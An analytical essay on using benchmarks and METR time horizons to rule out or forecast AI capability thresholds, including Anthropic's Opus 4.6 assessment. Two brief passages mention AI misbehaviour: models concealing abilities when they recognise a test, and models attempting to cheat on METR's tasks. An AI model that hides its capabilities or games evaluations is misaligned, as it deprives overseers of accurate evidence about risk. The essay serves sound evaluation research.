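Developers mostly use benchmarks to argue that a model has not reached a threshold. The argument is that reaching the threshold requires a certain ability, and that the model lacks this ability even when testers try hard to elicit it. If both claims are true, the model can't have reached the threshold, whatever else it can do.

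Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a set of small research tasks based on the company's own projects. Anthropic reasoned that an entry-level researcher could do most of them. It chose 0.6 as the score below which it was confident that a model had not reached Anthropic's AI research threshold. A higher score meant only that the company had to look more closely.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi suggests asking whether a model that passed all the tests for an ability would really have it. When the tests are meant to rule out a threshold, the model usually would not.

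Some tests have one cutoff for ruling out a threshold and a higher one for ruling it in. On Anthropic's long virology exercises, a score below 50% rules out an older biological weapons threshold, a score above 80% rules it in, and a score in between means more testing is needed. On one exercise, Opus 4.6 scored 79%, while the older Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.5% and 89%. Opus 4.6 did better on most of Anthropic's other biology tests, so a score this close to the 80% cutoff is weak evidence about which side of it the model belongs on. Anthropic treated Opus 4.6 as having reached the cutoff.

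It is easier to show that a model has reached a threshold when the test is the dangerous act itself. One verified case of a model finding an unknown flaw in a hardened system and building a working exploit for it proves that the model can do this. But OpenAI's Critical level requires doing so across many systems, so a single case would not show that a model has reached it.

### How much do 20 failures establish?

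Suppose a model fails a task in all of 20 independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^20. The highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A model that never succeeded in the test could therefore still succeed about one time in seven. At that rate, someone who made ten attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

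| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of a success in ten more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

These limits apply only to the tasks and set-up the testers used. If each of the 20 attempts was at a different task, the 14% is a limit on the average success rate across tasks of that kind, and the model might still succeed every time at a few of them.

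A better harness can also greatly change the result. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make a piece of low-level machine-learning code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up would take an expert about eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. Opus 4.6's best result was 190-fold with the standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one. The same model therefore seemed capable of slightly less than a day of expert work with the first harness and more than a week with the second. Repeating the test with the standard harness might never have revealed the difference.

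A model that recognises a test could also conceal what it can do, which weakens any reassuring result, however many attempts it covers.

### When models start to pass

A benchmark can be used to show that a model has not reached a threshold only if the model fails the test. If the model passes, it may or may not have reached the threshold.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level that any model seems able to reach. For each benchmark, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best models and divided it by the gap's standard error, which measures how much it could vary by chance. If the result is R, then

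saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when there is no gap and approaches 0 as the gap becomes large compared with chance variation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high.

That count depends heavily on how the study measures chance variation. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands. To keep the largest from dominating the calculation, Akhtar and colleagues treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. The index is 0.84 (high) if the benchmark is treated as having 20 questions, but 0.03 (low) if all 400 are counted.

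Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by repeating the analysis with the real number of questions. The benchmarks ranked in much the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of what share of all benchmarks are saturated.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private. Private questions may stop a model from memorising answers, but models can still get better at the task.

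A benchmark that can't rank the best models can sometimes still show that none of them has reached a threshold. Suppose any model that has reached the threshold would score at least 60%. If the five best models all score about 5%, the benchmark can't rank them, but it shows that all five are below the threshold. If their scores range from 65% to 95%, the benchmark ranks them well, but any of them might have reached the threshold.

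Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, present a mathematical model in which a question's usefulness is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z is how much developers or models have been able to prepare for the question. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals capability. As models improve, the easier questions stop being useful, leaving the hardest ones, which few experts can write, to provide the information. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. They support this with data from a hiring platform, where work that requires expert judgement earns a premium.

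Their formula measures how well a question separates current models. A question far beyond all of them has almost no value for separating them, but it's ideal for showing that they haven't reached a threshold, provided that a model past the threshold could answer it. Questions for ranking models should therefore differ from questions for ruling out that a threshold has been reached.

Even very hard questions may not stay hard for long. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores come from different versions of the set. The original had 50 problems, and the corrected version that Epoch AI published in June 2026 had 43. The correction was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath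 problems.

The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest. In July 2025, the benchmark gave strong grounds for ruling out advanced mathematical ability, but 14 months later it no longer did.

### The top of METR's scale

When a model approaches the limit of METR's tasks, estimates of its time horizon become very uncertain. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR (2026) had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the smaller set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists newer figures from METR's data file as of October 2026.

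| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, smaller set | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger set | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger set | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | not given |

The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell by half on the larger set, though part of the change may come from corrections METR made to its calculations in March 2026. Even with the extra tasks, the upper limit remained high for Opus 4.6, which came out three months after Opus 4.5. If a threshold required a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, METR's results would rule out that Opus 4.5 had reached it. They wouldn't rule it out for Opus 4.6, even though the best estimate for that model is only 12 hours.

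The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and it has few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually fails. The model's success rate also falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Its horizon is 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a steepness of

β = ln 4 / ln(720/70) ≈ 0.59

If the model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would be about twice as long (a factor of 1.5^(1/0.59)). With only ten tasks of that length, one more success would raise the observed rate from 50% to 60%. Similarly, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20 hours.

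METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is only a lower limit. It can't show whether the model has reached a threshold of 40 or 400 hours, but it would be good evidence that the model had reached a threshold requiring a horizon of ten hours on this kind of task.

GPT-6 Astra has come close to the limit of another set of tasks, which measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour. The researchers had forecast that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028, so even the lowest estimate is ahead of their forecast.

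### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a model would have reached its AI research threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. The company had built its own tests to rule this out, and the model passed most of them:

| Test | Mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100-fold | 190-fold, or 427-fold with an experimental harness |
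| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Building a harness that improves a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | about 21 and 22 in two versions |
| Small research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version | error of 5.3 or lower | 5.86 (not passed) |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 66% (not passed) |

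Anthropic didn't use the two remaining failures to rule out that the threshold had been reached. It estimates that passing the compiler test would take a person about 40 hours, and the mark on the forecasting test is an expert's result. An entry-level researcher might well fail either test, so a model that fails could still be able to do that researcher's job.

Opus 4.6 also fell just short on an easier test, solving an average of 21.2 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, where the mark was 22.5. This test was for a lower checkpoint, the ability to do software tasks that take two to eight hours. Since the model passed most of the research tests, flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified are a likelier explanation for the result than a lack of that ability. Anthropic had already adopted the safeguards for the checkpoint.

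Most of the tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better harnesses and tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the remaining five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as none out of 16.

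METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. One of the five never directly answered the question, so METR considered it more accurate to say that 15 people answered "unlikely" and one gave no direct answer. The lowest probability option was "less than 50%", which covers both people who thought replacement almost impossible and people who put it at 45%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

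The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title included the stricter safety level that the answers would help to rule in or out, and the key question was about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because programmers in its own trial had misjudged how much AI was helping them.

Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could only lower the count. Anyone who had misread the question and answered "unlikely" had no chance to correct it. The original result of five out of 16 is also uncertain, since it is compatible with about 14% to 56% of similar staff giving those answers.

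METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. This is a reasonable way to rule out a threshold, but a developer can't do it before a release because it depends on public use.

Anthropic's most direct evidence was probably its records of real work. It reported that Opus 4.6 had failed a significant number of tasks that would have been straightforward for entry-level researchers. This supports both premises of the argument fairly well, because the job requires such tasks and the model couldn't do them. But Anthropic didn't publish how many tasks there were or what they involved.

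METR also pointed out that ruling out full automation of research doesn't rule out greatly accelerating it. AI systems could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. Such systems would fail a test of whether they could replace a researcher, but they could still make progress much faster.

Anthropic said it was less confident that this model had not crossed the threshold than it had been for any previous model, and it expected models in the near future to cross it. It therefore prepared the report on sabotage risk that the threshold would have required. The required security was also already in place, so a mistake about the threshold would have had limited consequences.

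For biological weapons, Anthropic could still point to failures by people using the model. PhD-level experts with Opus 4.6 wrote plans for reconstructing a difficult virus that contained an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8. It had recently lowered this cutoff from 4.5, but the result was above both. Experts using Opus 4.5 had averaged only 5.6 critical errors, but they had four days instead of three, so the extra day may explain the whole difference.

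A developer can also rule out a threshold by comparing a model with a stronger one. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one. If the stronger model hasn't reached a threshold, the weaker one probably hasn't either. Benchmarks are well suited to this comparison because they only have to rank the two models, but the conclusion is no more reliable than the original assessment of the stronger model.

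### Will today's benchmarks still rule anything out in 2027?

Lawrence Chan of METR predicted in early 2026 that, if AI kept improving at its current pace, probably no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models by mid-2027. One of his reasons was cost. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, which he thought could easily cost over a million dollars. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, which Lee reports, it would cost $160,000, so Chan must be assuming much more expensive specialists. He also argued that models may saturate a benchmark before its makers have finished it, which is harder to dispute.

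METR's newest tasks may be a counterexample. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results from METR, published in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models had to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

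If frontier models still fail METR's 2026 tests in mid-2027, the tests measure a real weakness. Whether they rule out a threshold depends on the threshold. Poor judgement is good evidence that a model can't replace a researcher, but much weaker evidence that AI can't double the pace of research, since people could supply the judgement.

Unsolved research problems have a similar limitation. They can't saturate as a group, because there will always be more of them, and no answer can leak before somebody finds it. But most human experts also fail to solve them, so a model could fail all of them and still be able to do everything a threshold describes.

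Chan's prediction is also limited to frontier models and to benchmarks. An old benchmark could still show that a weaker model, including many open-weight models, has not reached a threshold. Trials with people, such as the one with virus plans, might still show this for frontier models after the benchmarks have saturated.

Chan himself raises the more basic problem that looking for better ways to rule out dangerous capabilities assumes that models don't have them. Once a model does have them, an accurate test can't rule them out. When a model passes a test, developers have to decide whether the test was too easy or the model is dangerous.

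### What developers relied on when they made their decisions

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main decisions since July 2025 rested on different kinds of evidence. The last column gives each model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index (the ECI), or the scores of models released around the same time.

| Model and date | Decision | Main evidence | Was it public? | Precautionary? | Nearest ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
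| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology | Biology tests, but no definitive evidence of help to novices | Results in the system card | Yes | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity | Hacking tests | Results in the system card | Yes | 150 (GPT-5) to about 158 (GPT-5.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI research threshold not reached | Survey of 16 staff | Summary only | Partly, since Anthropic wrote the risk report anyway | 150 (GPT-5) to about 158 (GPT-5.5) |
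| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Expert assessments and internal tests | Mostly not | At first, in August | 167 (Astra) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 and AI research not reached | For AI research, an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times | The estimate, but not the internal data | Not for AI research | 167 (Astra) |
| Anthropic's future models, November 2026 | AI research threshold reached | Expected rate of progress | Mostly redacted | Based on a forecast | None |

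The November decision Zinner reported followed a METR investigation inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October and saw results from unreleased models. On Anthropic's internal index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was also close to double, with a range of 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain.

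This evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic's rate of progress had already doubled, because a twofold increase is well inside both ranges. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could declare the threshold met without establishing whether its rate of progress has already doubled, because an expected doubling is enough.

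Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence about the company's overall pace.

### Would a public score have identified the crossings?

No ECI score would have identified these thresholds. OpenAI assigned High in biology when the best models had an ECI of about 150, High in cybersecurity at a somewhat higher score, and Critical at 167. There is only one case of each, and the scores alone couldn't have shown which field had become dangerous. An outsider could still have used 150 as a warning level for biology after July 2025. That would have flagged Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with an ECI of 151.6, as worth testing in April 2026.

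Hacking benchmarks come closer to showing whether a threshold has been reached, but they suggest different dates. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercise in November 2025, three months before OpenAI first assigned a model to High. In February 2026, the month of that assignment, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had solved about 100% of Cybench, a public set of similar exercises, when given 30 attempts at each. After that, Cybench could hardly have shown whether a later model was approaching Critical, the level that OpenAI assigned to Astra in September.

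A precautionary decision also doesn't show when a model gained an ability. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High without firm evidence that either had reached that level. The dates of these decisions show when OpenAI could no longer confidently rule the level out. Public scores may predict that moment better than they predict when a model gains the ability, since anyone can see when models begin to pass most of a benchmark. Cybench fits this pattern, but it is only one example and was chosen in hindsight.

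The companies' policies also make their decisions hard to predict from scores. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The companies have since revised some of these policies, and the study assessed what they promised rather than what they did. But if a policy doesn't specify what evidence would be enough, an outsider and the company could reach different verdicts from the same test results.

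Public scores were least useful for Anthropic's AI research threshold. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the highest ECI score rose by about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 or 15 since 2024. That looks like steady progress, but Anthropic's internal index showed the pace nearly doubling. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had not sped up apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 times, in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 times, in METR's estimate. The two indices also measure different things, because the highest ECI score can come from any company's model, while Anthropic's threshold is about its own progress.

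## Can trends in public scores date a threshold crossing?

To date a threshold crossing, a forecaster needs a measurable target, a trend on a scale that keeps its meaning over time, and a reason to think that a particular level on that scale corresponds to the threshold. Forecasters often use METR's time horizon because its record goes back to 2019 and its units are easy to compare with real work. Extrapolating the trend is simple, but the resulting date depends heavily on choices that the test results don't determine.

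### From a 12-hour horizon to a one-month task

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated 50% time horizon of 12 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. The horizon has to double this many times:

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

METR's results for models released since 2024 give a doubling time of 89 days. At that rate, 3.8 doublings take about 11 months. The results since 2019 give a doubling time of 196.5 days, at which they take about 25 months. The forecast date is therefore January 2027 or February 2028, depending on which trend is used.

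The choice of target matters even more:

| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 89 days per doubling | Date at 196.5 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 3.8 | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7.2 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| One-year tasks (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.4 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| One-year tasks (2,000 hours), 80% success | 10.7 | September 2028 | November 2031 |

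The rows for 80% success start from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, on the assumption that it grows as fast as the 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the two trends as very similar. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the date almost as much as lengthening the task from a month to a year.

Nobody has shown which of these targets, if any, matches Anthropic's AI research threshold. A forecaster who thinks the right level is somewhere between one week (40 hours) and one year has a range of 5.6 doublings, which would take over 16 months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one.

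The starting point is also uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so at the faster rate the wait for a one-month horizon could be four to 15 months. An error in the starting point shifts the date by the same amount for any target, but an error in the doubling time shifts it more for distant targets.

The forecast also goes beyond what METR had measured. None of the tasks METR used to test Opus 4.6 took people longer than 30 hours, and a 167-hour task is more than five times as long.

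### Why the doubling time depends on the years included

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR recalculated the trend in January 2026, when it expanded its set of tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
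|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Each of these fits assumes that the growth rate was constant over the whole period. Growth was slower before 2024, so including the earlier years lengthens the estimated doubling time. The two figures for the full period are almost identical partly because both use the same old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't retest.

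The 89-day figure is the better guide if the faster growth since 2024 continues, but the longer average may be better if the cause was temporary. One possible cause is that developers have recently put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep increasing its share once it uses most of their computing power. The fitted trend can't show whether this caused the faster growth, or whether something else will sustain that growth when the increase ends.

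Using only the newest models isn't a solution, because chance has a large effect over short periods. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had a horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of roughly two months. But Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7.2 hours if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, while the horizons of most other models hardly change. If Opus 4.5's horizon also hardly changes, the doubling time becomes a little over four months.

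*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* compares GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. METR's uncertainty intervals for the two models still overlap substantially. The trend is hard to see within a single year, although it is clear over several.

### How revisions move the date

METR's January revision lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. In the one-month example, that change alone brings the date forward by more than four months, although no model had improved.

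METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the new series measures a slightly different quantity. It considers the new set an improvement overall. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had penalised steep curves and so made all the curves slightly too flat (METR, 2026). A strong model passes most of METR's tasks, so most of its results lie on the upper part of the curve. A flatter curve through those results falls to 50% success at a longer task length, which makes the model's horizon look longer. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

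The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, which delays the one-month forecast by 24 days at the faster rate and 54 days at the slower one. The mistake therefore affected the date much less than the choice of years did.

METR also tried other ways of analysing the same results, and some had larger effects. When it counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed by Opus 4.6, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this change improved its results. Without the failures on very easy tasks, the curve relating success to task length was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter length. A separate adjustment for errors in the estimated task lengths gave about 7.6 hours, though METR is very unsure of that figure.

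Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so METR's trend may be somewhat too steep, though the effect is modest over a long period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.5 months if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, or about every 5 months if it is 7.2 hours.

Models may also cross one stretch of METR's scale unusually quickly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. For these systems, difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

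Frontier models crossed the easy stretch of the scale in the two years when horizons rose from about four minutes, with GPT-4, to about an hour, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Some of that growth may reflect the scale rather than better models. The easy stretch can't explain the rise from one hour to 12 over the following year, so Fithian's finding doesn't explain away the recent fast growth.

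METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published their results. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially. The new tasks are much longer and should better measure time horizons above 16 hours. They also create another break in the series, and connecting the old and new results requires testing enough of the same models on both sets of tasks.

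### Costa's audit of the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data. The planned analysis needed strong assumptions that the data couldn't support, so Costa audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems and evidence published up to 12 August 2026.

Many forecasts rely on the relationship between capability and training compute. To estimate it, a forecaster needs both numbers for the same systems, and Costa found only seven systems that had a compute estimate and a METR time horizon:

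| | 27 closed systems | 35 open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Has a compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| Has a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Has both | 7 | 0 |

None of the closed systems from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate, so these estimates are scarcest for the newest closed models, which are probably the closest to capability thresholds. Open-weight models can't make up for the missing data, because none of those in the sample has a METR horizon. METR had measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but Costa used results from the newer set of tasks. Replacing a benchmark can thus exclude useful older results from an analysis.

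METR's own trend uses release dates, so it doesn't need compute estimates. But extrapolating it assumes that whatever drove past progress, including growth in compute, will continue at a similar pace.

Costa also tested whether METR's old and new task sets use the same scale, by comparing the seven models that METR had measured on both (a different group from the seven with compute estimates). The comparison fits the equation

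log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If b were 1, the new tasks would multiply every model's horizon by the same factor, and the doubling time would stay the same. Costa estimates b at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old scale corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's new figure of 131. The change of scale would therefore account for most of the apparent speed-up between the two versions. The match between the two figures isn't independent confirmation, since both calculations use METR's measurements.

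Seven models are too few to detect small changes. Costa calculates that a change of scale had to be around 25% for this comparison to have about an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10% change would take about 31 shared models.

Costa's second comparison was between the question-answering benchmark MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. It used six models, but would need about 23 to detect a change of 10%. The slope was 0.98 when Costa converted scores to log odds and 1.31 with plain percentages, so how the analyst expresses the scores can affect whether the scale appears to have changed. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, so it isn't simply a new edition of the same test.

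A 10% change of scale has only a small effect on a short forecast. In the one-month example, it would turn a wait of 11 months into about 10 or 12. But three revisions that each stretched the scale by 10% would together stretch it by a third.

Costa also finds that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73.2%) come from METR. These results share tasks, scoring rules and methods of analysis, so a flaw in any of those could affect many results. But the percentage probably overstates METR's dominance, because the 52 results appear to be the 50% and 80% horizons of 26 models, and both horizons for each model come from the same runs. Counting each model once gives METR 26 of 45 results, or 58%.

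The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa chose the systems partly because they were important or useful for the original analysis, so the percentages describe that sample and don't apply to all published AI evaluations. The estimate of 1.206 also treats the old horizons as exact, although they have wide margins of error. The finding that METR's scale changed is more secure, because METR's own tables show older models moving down and newer ones moving up.

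### What if the pace of progress changes?

All the dates in the one-month example assume a constant doubling time. In the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress with a fixed number of researchers and chips is steadily exponential only in the borderline case between slowing down and speeding up. Companies have kept adding both, so a shortage of electricity or money could slow progress, while AI's own contribution to research could speed it up.

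Epoch AI has suggested watching its combined index of benchmark scores for an acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data, its method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. The simulated changes happened on a single date, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

Outsiders would also need scores from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the evidence included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Without these models, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that the pace had barely changed, however good the detection method.

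If growth in time horizons had sped up by the same factor, the 11-month wait in the example would shrink to about six months. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, perhaps less than a year away. That forecast lacks a justified target level, since nobody knows what score on Anthropic's index would correspond to AI research without people. METR also warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

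### How have forecasts turned out?

Horizons grew faster than METR's original trend predicted. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication. A seven-month doubling time would have produced only 2.4-fold growth. The same author warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

The next test was inconclusive. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, so the best horizon in mid-June 2026 should have been about 33 hours at the faster rate or 19 hours at the slower one. That month, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and 71 hours when it excluded them. The first estimate is below both forecasts and the second is above both, so whether progress appeared to be behind or ahead of schedule depended on how METR scored cheating.

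Expert judgement has also underestimated benchmark progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competitive programming problems, was 14%, but the actual score was 33%. If this benchmark's scores rise with capability as quickly as those of ARC-AGI or WeirdML, the two benchmarks Epoch AI used to illustrate its index, going from 14% to 33% would require a gain of about 5 or 14 points on the index. At 15 points a year, the forecast was roughly four to 11 months behind.

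Forecasts of AI's effect on research have been too low as well. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR's overall estimate for Anthropic was a speed-up of close to two times, although the low end of its range was 1.3.

Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores, but outside computing they have overestimated what people would achieve with AI. Experts and superforecasters expected 27% of beginners with AI to complete the core sequence in the virus laboratory trial, and only 5.2% did. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict when AI will cross a biological weapons threshold.

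AI progress appears ahead of or behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, depending on the measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the scenario with OpenAI's data on how its models perform on real research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task the models could complete at 80% success grew much more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend would predict. But thezvi considers the acceleration METR found at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario.

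Both assessments could be correct. Naam looked at the length of real tasks at OpenAI, while METR estimated the pace of progress at Anthropic, where people still direct the research. AI could speed up research a good deal by doing many short tasks. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic. But Anthropic's threshold concerns replacing researchers or doubling the pace of progress, and these results suggest that AI might do one well before the other.

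### The case for extrapolating anyway

Despite these problems, considerable evidence supports METR's trend. Horizons have grown over seven years and through several generations of models. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date).

METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also points out that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Forecasters therefore can't use the existing results to predict when a slowdown might come.

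Extrapolation also makes its assumptions explicit. Someone who disagrees with the one-month forecast can adjust the doubling time, the target or the required reliability and see how the date changes. An expert's hunch is much harder to examine this way.

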